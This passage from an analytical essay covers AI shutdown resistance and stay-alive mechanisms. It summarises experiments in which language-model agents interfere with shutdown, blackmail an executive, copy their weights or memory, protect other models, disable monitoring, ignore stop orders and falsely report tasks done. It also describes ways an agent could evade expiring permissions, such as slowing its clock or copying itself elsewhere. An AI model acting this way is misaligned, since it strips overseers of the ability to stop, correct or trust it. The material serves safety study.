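Thorstad questions the setting, in which nobody has asked the agent to do anything, but leaves most of the conditions unchallenged. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk and still drop it when its owner says so. Its preference when given the order differs from its preference without one. Thorstad accepts that the first theorem may describe agents that have received no request, but operators normally make requests.

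A request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful, because people are more likely to order a shutdown in that case. An agent that wants good results may then prefer to be off, and by Thornley's theorem it would help cause its own shutdown. The request also becomes part of what has happened, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it interfered with the button after they had told it to stop. The sixth condition would then fail, and the theorem would no longer apply.

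Thorstad is concerned with existential catastrophe, roughly the permanent loss of humanity's future. To conclude that agents would resist shutdown even when resisting would lead to such a catastrophe, one would have to show that they would badly misunderstand what people want, or hardly care, even after emphatic warnings. Thorstad thinks Thornley's paper doesn't show this, and argues that failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe against their orders. Some designs meant to prevent resistance also make agents less useful, so Thorstad thinks it matters whether the danger justifies the loss of usefulness.

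The reply is persuasive for the extreme case, but most corrections are more ordinary. An agent that an engineer stops because of a billing error has little reason to expect disaster, and if it is confident, it may think her order is a mistake, as the 99% sure robot did. Whether it complies then depends largely on whether it gives weight to her wishes even when it thinks she is wrong. Neither Thornley's theorems nor Thorstad's reply can settle whether a particular agent gives them weight, because that depends on its training. Experiments have found that some language-model agents resist shutdown and others comply.

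### Machines built to preserve themselves

Some researchers want machines to have self-preservation as a goal. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should, like a living thing, put self-preservation above its other goals. They point out that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. Living things have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive. They do this through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and body chemistry within the narrow range that life requires.

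Such a machine would monitor its own condition and act to keep it within safe limits. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes a description of this monitoring as the "artificial equivalent of feeling". Man and Damasio expect it to make machines more intelligent and better at surviving. It could also protect a machine from hazards its designers didn't anticipate. For example, a robot that detects a tear in its covering can stop dragging it over gravel without having a rule about gravel.

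However, a robot can protect itself without making survival its highest goal. JPL's spacecraft protect themselves so that they can keep receiving orders, and Murphy and Woods's rule puts a smooth transfer of control ahead of the robot's protection. In the off-switch game, the robot pursues the person's goals rather than its own, and it keeps itself in working order only as far as that serves her.

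If survival ranks above everything else, an order to shut down conflicts with the machine's top goal, even after its work is finished. Even a weaker survival goal is hard to make neutral about shutdown. Suppose a robot gains a point for every hour that its battery and temperature stay within range. It gains nothing while off, so it has a reason to stay on. If it instead loses a point for every hour out of range, it loses nothing while off, so a robot in poor condition has a reason to get itself switched off. This is the difficulty in Thornley's second theorem, and it comes from how the designer scores the robot's condition, not from any task.

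### Obstacles and instructions

An agent with no trace of self-preservation could still resist correction. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, observes that an agent is of little use for long projects if it gives up at the first setback. But the same persistence becomes resistance to correction if the agent treats a person's intervention as one more obstacle. Chin proposes building agents whose goal includes complying with such interventions.

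That helps only if the agent recognises an intervention. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new server overnight. When the connection drops, it tries again. When the disk fills up, it clears space. When its login expires, it uses a second account that the company has given it for this purpose. Then an engineer notices that the agent is damaging the records and revokes its login. The agent receives the same error message as when its login expired, so it switches to the second account and carries on.

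The agent has overcome its operator's attempt to stop it without predicting a shutdown or placing any value on its own survival. Like the monitor that restarted the payment service, it received a signal that could have meant either a fault or an order. If the engineer had also sent an explicit instruction to stop, the agent could have known which it was. Without one, it could still have asked before using the second account, though this would have caused a few hours' delay on the nights when the login really had expired.

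## What experiments with language-model agents show

The agent that switched to its second account could not tell an order from a fault. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which an agent does learn that someone is about to shut it down, and some agents interfere. The researchers disagree about why. An agent may keep running because the software around it starts it again, because it has misread its instructions, or because it is pursuing a goal that shutdown would block.

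### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The largest study comes from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and used a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would shut it down. If a model still answered later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting shutdown.

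According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when their instructions did not tell them to allow it. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message made clear that the order applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

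Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation. Developers usually put standing rules there, and models are supposed to treat it as more authoritative than a user's message. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Chin gives a rate of about 90% for Grok 4 under the strongest wording, far above Thorstad's 2%. The position of the instruction may explain the difference.

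Thorstad objects that the evidence comes from a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that one model out of 13 accounted for most of the resistance. He argues that the other results could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. Even so, an operator has to word and place the instruction correctly before knowing that a stop will be necessary.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a later version of the test, in which a language model used a robot dog's camera to steer it around a room on patrol. Pressing a big red button in the room would shut the dog down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes interfered with the shutdown. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Ten trials are too few to compare the two rates, since 3 out of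 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made interference rarer in simulation but did not end it.

The button sent a request to software that the model could reach, rather than cutting the power, so it would not meet the ISO standard for emergency stops. This design made it possible for the model's interference to succeed, though the attempt itself came from the model's behaviour.

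### Unclear orders, unfinished work or self-preservation

A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the maths test to find out why models failed it. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of each version with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown halfway through meant failing the task. The team also used a stricter measure than Palisade's. A run counted as a failure to comply unless the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown, even if it only looked around first.

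With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. When the user told it in advance that it must comply, it did so in 84%. In the remaining runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of them, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle.

The team then told the model that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. They also explained that complying meant requesting the next problem, because the model had sometimes sent no command at all, apparently as a way of accepting shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when the team added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, with and without that addition.

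In another version, the shutdown order came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied in every run, even with the original, unclear instructions. The table compares these results with the predictions of each explanation.

| Change to the test | Unclear instructions | Pursuit of the task | Staying on as a goal in itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt puts shutdown above the task | Resistance ends | Resistance ends if the model ranks orders above the task | Resistance continues unless the order outweighs survival | Ended in Google DeepMind's three models; fell to 2% in Grok 4 |
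| The order comes after the task is finished | Resistance ends | Resistance ends | Resistance continues | Ended in all three models |
| The model is told it will never run again | Little change | Resistance may rise, because the task can never resume | Resistance rises | Rose in Palisade's tests |
| Shutdown has priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | Little change | Little change | Resistance may return | No resistance in any of the three models |

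The second row reports the test suggested earlier for the warehouse robots, and its results count against self-preservation as the explanation. The best-supported classification for Gemini, o3 and o4-mini is therefore a misread instruction. They received two conflicting orders and ranked them differently from the person who wrote them. Grok 4 is harder to classify this way because it still interfered in 67% of trials after an order that explicitly covered the unfinished task. That looks more like pursuing the task against a clear instruction.

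The third row is the best evidence for self-preservation. Chin reports that models resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them they would never run again, which Palisade labelled survival behaviour. But a permanent shutdown also ends any chance of finishing the maths problems later, so even a model that cared only about the problems would have more reason to resist it. In a better test, models would finish the task before being told either that they would restart tomorrow or that they never would. If those told they would never restart resisted more, unfinished work could not be the reason.

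One reader of Google DeepMind's post objected that the problem wasn't "ambiguity", since the models did reason that shutdown would stop them reaching their goal, but gave that reasoning less weight than a clear order. A reply in the same discussion argued that this was narrow reasoning to be expected from any model with an unfinished job, and not evidence of a general tendency to stay on. The two sides expect the same behaviour from today's models but differ about later ones, because if training on longer tasks strengthens such reasoning, a sentence in the prompt may no longer be enough to override it. A prompt also can't list every harmful shortcut in advance.

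Chin reports that Palisade's researchers have suggested another cause. Developers train models on maths and programming problems by rewarding correct answers, and this may also reward working around obstacles. Such a habit would resemble that of the robot that learned to avoid the loading bay, and would not require the model to predict anything about shutdown. The researchers do not regard the matter as settled. In an update quoted in Turner's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, they wrote that the lack of robust explanations "is not ideal".

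Google DeepMind's team does not regard its wording as a general solution. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team also tried Palisade's clarified prompts, which worked less well than its own. It sees the result mainly as a warning about accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

### Blackmail, and what training changed

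Other experiments gave models more time and information to plan with. Chin describes tests in which Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages showing that it was going to be replaced. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable the monitoring in less than 1%. The model was pursuing a goal, but the experimenters had supplied that goal and told the model to put it first.

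In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at a fictional firm. The models read emails showing that an executive planned to shut them down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made such threats rarer but did not eliminate them. The models were pursuing a goal, since a threat aimed at the one person who can cancel the shutdown is hard to explain as a misreading. However, the scenario offered few other ways to reach that goal.

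Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Claude's training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In a situation unlike those chats, the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

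The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. The average rate of bad behaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

Training on less direct data worked better still. In this data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of it did as well as 85 million tokens of the examples that resembled the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit the principles Anthropic has published for it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

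According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model released since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but a zero can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, scored almost zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Its score may also have depended on recognising the test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

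### Models that protect other models

A model may also interfere with the shutdown of another AI agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an office task and let them learn that doing it properly would lead to another agent's deletion. All eight sometimes protected the other agent, although nobody had asked them to. Some gave it better marks than it deserved or interfered with its shutdown, and some copied its weights to another server.

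The supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes one scenario in which a company is closing a server and tells its agent to save only the files updated in 2025 or later. An older file contains another agent's weights, so following the rule means losing them. The first agent has a memory of how the two cooperated in earlier games, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Potter and colleagues found some protection of the other agent even at the lowest score. Protection increased with better cooperation, and the highest rate was 99%.

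The prompts left the agents few good options. According to the prompts, the agent would have no chance to ask for clarification and did not need permission to complete its task. An employee who found an irreplaceable file on a deletion list would probably ask someone before deleting it. An agent could still refuse openly, and some Claude models did, calling the other agent's shutdown unethical. An open refusal at least lets the operator give the job to someone else. The follow-up study also reproduced the behaviour in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that developers use to run agents, so the behaviour does not depend entirely on the original test software.

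An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five models but not its size. With 50 runs per condition, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 37% to 63%. The replication's results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different figures when they reran that model. A language model did some of the scoring in both studies, which is another source of error.

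The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, and suggests something more like a manager's reluctance to give a colleague a bad review.

A misreading does not explain all of this behavior. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, the model acknowledged the conflict with its instructions in its written reasoning and gave a justification. If that reasoning accurately reflects why it acted, the model was pursuing a goal other than its assigned task or its own survival.

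Lynch and colleagues found a related case in which a model blocked a modification. In a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro was assigned to run a training job that it reasoned would leave another model unable to withdraw its consent. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Ten other models never secretly interfered in 200 runs, though many altered or paused the job and told the team. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures because they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini.

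### Newer models and the restrictions they meet

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports large improvements over the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a related problem, which is that models persist after a restriction blocks them. The figures are for the highest reasoning setting, without the extra safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
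|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another route after a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during extremely hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |

The situations in the second row are the closest to that of the agent that lost its login and carried on with another account. OpenAI describes most of them as low-stakes, but Astra still looked for another route in almost a fifth of them. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding work to both eagerness to finish and a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. That would make it partly task pursuit and partly a misread instruction.

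A test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports both parts of this diagnosis. The institute gave Astra simulated security exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. Clearer rules prevented most attacks on outside targets, which occurred in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But in a set of runs chosen because such attacks were likely, Astra always considered what the exercise allowed and often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes proceeded after only automated replies.

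Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the exercise was a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret in either direction. Apollo Research had the same difficulty in its tests, where 41% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest included references to being evaluated. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short testing period were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

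Finding out why a model resists may also become harder. Google DeepMind's diagnosis relied partly on Gemini's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in it. Experiments that change one condition at a time, such as moving the shutdown order to after the task, do not depend on that reasoning being accurate.

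When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Persistence in the software around the model

An agent can keep running even when its model follows every instruction, because the model is only one part of it. The surrounding program may include a scheduled job that starts the agent at set times, a memory file that carries its task from one session to the next, and a supervisor that restarts it after a crash.

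Suppose an agent clears out a company mailbox in sessions that start every hour. At 10.20 its owner notices that it is deleting invoices and tells it to stop. The agent stops and confirms that it has. At 11.00 the scheduler starts a new session. The memory file lists 400 messages still to sort but not the owner's order, which was only in the earlier conversation, so the agent starts deleting again.

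This is a mechanism, like the restart rules of systemd and Kubernetes, and training the agent to obey would not remove it. The owner has to cancel the scheduled job as well. A better design would record a stop order outside the conversation and have the scheduler check that record before starting a session. The agent would then stay off until an authorized person cleared the order.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents lasting memory, email accounts and the ability to run commands, then had 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. The paper describes 11 cases, including some in which agents used up resources without limit or obeyed people other than their owners. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. An owner who asks an agent whether it has stopped should therefore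 also check which of its programs are still running. The study was exploratory, so it shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often.

Models can also set up persistent programs themselves. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal work, a user asked GPT-6 Astra for a helper that would run every hour, fix failing software tests and merge the repairs once they met certain conditions. Astra scheduled the helper as requested. Without being asked, it also enabled every action available in the connected systems and turned off the requirement that each action be approved. OpenAI classed this as serious misbehaviour.

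Stored memory can give a model something to protect. Lynch and colleagues simulated an agent, run by Gemini 3.1 Pro, that was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator ordered a shutdown. When the operator began winding it down, the agent copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make further copies. When told to remove the public copy, it removed the visible request for copies and secretly made another copy. In its reasoning, the agent described a risk of being deleted and a need to look after its own continuity. Neither an unclear instruction nor an unfinished task explains this well, so it is the strongest case here for self-preservation as a goal. However, it is a single transcript from a search for alarming behaviour, and the model may have been playing the rogue AI that the scenario seemed to call for.

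In another of their simulations, GPT-5.5 kept acting after a direct order to stop. It was working on the laptop of a company founder who was misleading his investors about a payment to himself. In one run, the model found the evidence and passed it to a lawyer. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but later, while he was away, it wrote to the investors and warned them not to rely on his figures. The model was pursuing a goal on the investors' behalf and showed no sign of protecting itself. But an agent that disregards a stop order when it is right about a fraud may also do so when it is wrong. The founder had only told the model to stop. Closing the agent's program or withdrawing its access to his email would have prevented the warning, whatever the model concluded.

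## Permission to run that must keep being renewed

An order to stop is useless if it never arrives, or if the system receives it and carries on, as GPT-5.5 did on the founder's laptop. Some engineers have therefore proposed that the operator keep sending the system short-lived permissions to run, called stay-alive signals. The system stops when one expires unless another has arrived, so the operator can stop it by sending nothing.

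### Death by default

The idea came from autonomic computing, the same field that produced the restart loop. In 2002 Roy Sterritt of the University of Ulster began work on what he called apoptotic computing, much of it with Mike Hinchey of NASA. The name comes from apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of cells in the body. In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt and Hinchey describe cells as programmed to die unless chemical signals keep suppressing the program. When a cell divides, it also receives an order to kill itself, and it dies unless another signal cancels that order. The suspected reason is that, although the body needs cell division to grow, a single cell that cannot stop dividing can become a tumour.

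The paper compares the stay-alive signal with the heartbeat, which a component sends to its manager so that the manager can restart it if the heartbeat stops. The manager sends the stay-alive signal to the component to confirm that it is still behaving properly and in the right place. If that signal stops, the component shuts itself down. A system that uses both needs a record of which components have shut themselves down, or the manager will restart them.

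Sterritt and Hinchey were thinking of mobile agents, programs that move from computer to computer. They cited other researchers' warning about a university mail server that had been out of use for years. When a new computer was given the old server's name, it received three-year-old emails that had been waiting elsewhere on the internet. A mobile agent could arrive just as late, with valid credentials, and install an obsolete upgrade. An agent that needed new permission every day to keep running would have stopped long before then.

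*Apoptotic Robotics*, by Sterritt, distinguishes a weak form of the idea from a strong one. In the weak form, a system destroys itself when it receives an explicit signal, much as the segments of the Xerox worm stopped on receiving the stop packet. In the strong form, it destroys itself unless a stay-alive signal arrives. Sterritt prefers the strong form for two reasons. An agent carrying new passwords may end up on a hostile computer, where a self-destruct signal will never reach it, and a robot that adapts its behaviour may learn to ignore such a signal.

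Both reasons depend on what enforces the expiry. Whoever controls the hostile computer can copy the passwords before the agent expires, or stop the clock the agent uses. A robot that can learn to ignore an order might also learn to ignore an expired permission, if the software that learns also checks the permission. A separate relay that cuts power to the motors when the signal stops would avoid this. Sterritt similarly calls for default mechanisms controlled by something beyond the "self".

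### A swarm that remained a plan

The main example was ANTS, NASA's planned swarm of asteroid-belt spacecraft. Most of the craft would be workers with one instrument each. Others, called rulers, would choose targets and direct the workers. If a worker misbehaved and could not repair itself, its ruler would withdraw the stay-alive signal. It would do the same to a craft damaged by a collision or one whose batteries no longer charged properly after months of use.

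Sterritt and Hinchey, in *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions*, call self-destruction the ultimate form of self-protection because losing one craft can protect the mission. However, a faulty ruler could withdraw the signal that lets healthy workers keep running, or a healthy worker could miss the signal while an asteroid blocked its radio. A swarm expected to lose most of its craft on arrival could withstand few such mistakes.

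In a milder version, the agent sleeps instead of dying. Biologists call a cell quiescent when it has left the cycle of growth and division but may re-enter it later. Sterritt and Hinchey, in *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems*, suggest that an agent about to install an old upgrade could go to sleep until someone confirms that it should proceed. Tech Briefs, NASA's magazine for inventions, notes that a sleeping craft can resume work if the concerns prove unfounded. A missed signal therefore does much less harm, but the craft needs a receiver that stays on while the rest of it sleeps.

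Little of this went beyond design. In 2004 Sterritt and Hinchey wrote that, without an agreed standard for agents, they could only put the proposal forward as a concept. About 15 years later, Sterritt, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Inspiration for Space 2.0 from Autonomous NanoTechnology Swarms Concept missions*, still described ANTS as a concept mission. They had experimented with four robots and then with a simulator for thousands, but to study cooperation rather than this mechanism. In one test, robots that had lost radio contact read messages from each other's screens. Sterritt (2020), in *Achieving Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Autonomic and Apoptotic Computing*, reports 16 patents and newer research on small satellites that would end their own missions to avoid adding to space debris. He also says people would rarely want a whole system to destroy itself, and the mechanism suits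 components better.

### Leases and certificates

Other engineers had already used expiring permissions. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. They wanted to let many computers keep local copies of a file without anyone using an outdated one. A computer that fetches the file also gets a lease on it, say for ten seconds. During that time, the server may not change the file without the computer's approval. To install a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one does not respond, the server waits for that lease to expire before making the change.

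This procedure combines a message with an expiry date. The message takes effect quickly if the network is working, and if it isn't, the expiry is still certain to take effect later. An operator could stop an AI agent the same way, by sending a stop order and withholding the next permission.

In Gray and Cheriton's calculations for an experimental operating system at Stanford, short leases added little to the server's load. Ten-second leases cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what it would be if computers checked before every use, and the server's total load was within 5% of what it would be if leases never expired.

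The method does depend on clocks. Because a lease takes time to arrive and clocks differ slightly, its holder has to treat it as shorter than the server does:

usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If a ten-minute permission takes one second to arrive and the clocks may differ by five seconds, the holder should stop after 9 minutes and 54 seconds. A holder whose clock runs too slowly will overrun. At half speed, ten minutes on its clock take 20 minutes of real time, so an agent that can adjust its own clock can extend its own permission.

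Web certificates avoid this weakness because the browser enforces the expiry, rather than the website that holds the certificate. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right website, and the browser rejects it after its end date, whatever the website's clock shows. If a thief steals the website's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate early. But McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and says that many people remain exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. His organisation, Let's Encrypt, therefore offers certificates that last 160 hours. The reasoning is the same as in Sterritt's first argument for the strong form.

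The vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, though industry rules will set a maximum of 47 days from March 2029. Frequent renewal is practical only if software does it, and some website owners still renew by hand.

### The arithmetic of expiry

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 AI agents. Each requests a new permission every two minutes, and each permission lasts ten minutes, so an agent stops only if five renewals in a row fail. If each renewal fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The 1,000 agents make about 263 million requests a year, so the operator can expect one accidental stop about every 38 years.

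But the failures are not independent if the issuer breaks down. During a 15-minute outage, all 1,000 agents stop, because each agent's permission expires between eight and ten minutes after the outage begins, depending on when the agent last renewed. One such outage a year would cause about 38,000 times as many accidental stops as all the independent failures.

An agent may also keep running for up to ten minutes after the operator stops renewing its permission. The table shows the effect of changing the expiry time while keeping the two-minute renewals.

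| Permission expires after | Accidental stops a year from independent failures | Effect of a 15-minute outage | Longest run after permission is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | about 26,000 | All agents stop | 4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.026 | All agents stop | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | practically none | No agent stops | 20 minutes |

A longer expiry time protects against outages but delays deliberate stops. An agent that can run for 15 minutes without a renewal can also run for 15 minutes after the operator withholds one, because it receives nothing in either case. The operator can shorten this delay by having the issuer answer a revoked agent's requests with a signed refusal. The agent then stops within two minutes, and continues until its permission expires only if no answer gets through.

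A second issuer would help with outages, as long as the two fail independently. But if either can renew a permission, both have to stop renewing it before the agent stops.

Another difficulty is that too many servers may need new leases at once, as happened in an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS keeps a lease on each physical server in its data centres and checks the server every few minutes. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how these checks began to fail late on 19 October 2025, when a database they relied on became unreachable. Leases gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. The database came back at 2.25 a.m., but so many servers needed new leases that the attempts to grant them timed out and rejoined the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming work and restarted parts of the management software,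 and by 5.28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

An issuer of stay-alive signals therefore has to be able to renew everything at once after an outage, or admit systems back in small groups. AWS had also limited the damage by having an expired lease block only new virtual machines from starting on a server. Machines already running there kept going, whereas a strict stay-alive rule would have stopped them all.

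### AI chips that need a licence

Under several proposals, the chips that train and run AI models would need renewable permission to operate, which a government or another authority would issue as a digitally signed licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed putting the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Some existing chips could perhaps have supported this within a year, but someone with physical access could have attacked the hardware.

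Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each new chip. His reason for the strong form is much the same as Sterritt's: nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

Each circuit controls some simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and keeps a counter of how many operations it may still perform. The counter starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authority, usually through the chip's owner. The authority signs a licence for that number with its secret key. The circuit checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip and adds the permitted amount to its counter. An old licence does not work because it carries a different random number. Every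 operation lowers the counter by one, and when the counter reaches zero, the circuit blocks the function.

An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the functions beside them. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of them would need only 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

A chip that counts operations needs no trustworthy clock, but its allowance then limits computation rather than elapsed time. An allowance that lasts a day at full speed lasts four days at a quarter of the speed, and an idle chip that stays powered on keeps its allowance. This suits an authority that wants to limit large training runs, which need a great deal of computation, but works less well for an operator who needs a particular agent to stop by noon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions licences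 based on either operations or clock time, and says that a physical drive could carry them to an isolated chip.

Petrie's circuits are still only a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware off-switches and licences enforced by hardware among the mechanisms that need further research and development. Even if manufacturers adopted these mechanisms, chips already in use would keep working without them for a long time, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out.

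### Blocked signals and unfinished tasks

Anyone who can cut the connection to the issuer can stop a system that depends on stay-alive signals, without stealing a key or forging an order. If the system instead runs until it receives a stop order, the same attacker could block that order and keep a dangerous system running. The choice between the two designs depends on which outcome is worse. A hospital ventilator should keep working when its network fails, while an agent that can move a company's money should probably stop.

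Where stopping is the better default, engineers can make the attack harder. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying a storage device to the site. However, a chip may then also run for days after the authority withdraws its approval. The authority's secret key needs protection too. A thief could use it to issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never run again. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each use, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

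No engineering measure can ensure that the issuer uses its power well. *Resourced Authority* (2026) locates governing authority in the signing key, and whoever holds that key could also shut down a lawful user by declining to renew its permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) mentions letting chips accept a licence from any one of several governments. No single government could then shut the chips down, but stopping a dangerous user would require all of them to refuse.

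A permission may also run out in the middle of a task. An agent can often avoid this by checking the time left before it begins anything it cannot safely interrupt. If a payment between two accounts takes up to three minutes and the permission has two minutes left, the agent should renew first. If this fails, expiry can trigger an orderly shutdown instead of an immediate one. "Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees" discusses always allowing a basic set of safe actions, and "The Open-Weight Paradox" says that an expired licence could slow a chip down instead of shutting it off. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, so its controls should not depend on renewals.

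Expiry can also set off other protective features. During the AWS outage, some machines behind Redshift, a database service, could not refresh their expired credentials, so automation tried to replace them. New machines could not start at the time, so the databases were stuck partway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS finished restoring them early on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began.

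### Agents that secure their own renewals

An agent whose goal takes time must keep running to reach it, so it has the same reason to obtain renewals as to prevent its off switch from being used. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) studied a related situation in a simulation where language-model agents needed energy to survive. Many explored together for new sources, but some attacked others when their own energy was low. In another test, the task required agents to cross a lethal poison zone to reach a treasure, and some hesitated at its edge. The results changed when the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, so the behavior may reflect how the models interpreted the scene more than any lasting drive.

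Engineers can block many of the ways an agent could extend its own permission. They can keep the signing key on a separate device, put the timer where the agent cannot adjust it, and make other systems reject the agent's requests once its permission has expired. The strong form has an advantage over a stop order, because an agent that blocks its stay-alive signal only stops sooner, whereas one that blocks a stop order keeps running, at least for the moment. But the agent might still copy itself to a computer that requires no permission, or start an ordinary program there to continue its work.

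Automatic renewal is a weakness even when the agents behave well. Nobody can approve 1,000 agents by hand every two minutes, so the operator will have a program do it. If that program renews every permission unless someone objects, the agents again run by default until a person intervenes. "Resourced Authority" proposes separating a slow process, in which people decide whether to issue a licence, from a fast one, in which the device enforces the licence's limits. A company could apply this by letting the program renew permissions every two minutes, but only until Friday, when a manager has to review the agents' work and approve another week.

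An agent that can predict the Friday review has a reason to influence it. It may do so by working well, by hiding its mistakes, or by persuading the manager that stopping now would be expensive. Separate logs and independent tests make mistakes harder to hide, but the agent can still mislead the manager, who has to talk to it to judge its work. Its goals determine whether it reports honestly when doing so could prevent the next renewal.

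## Objectives and training under which an agent accepts correction

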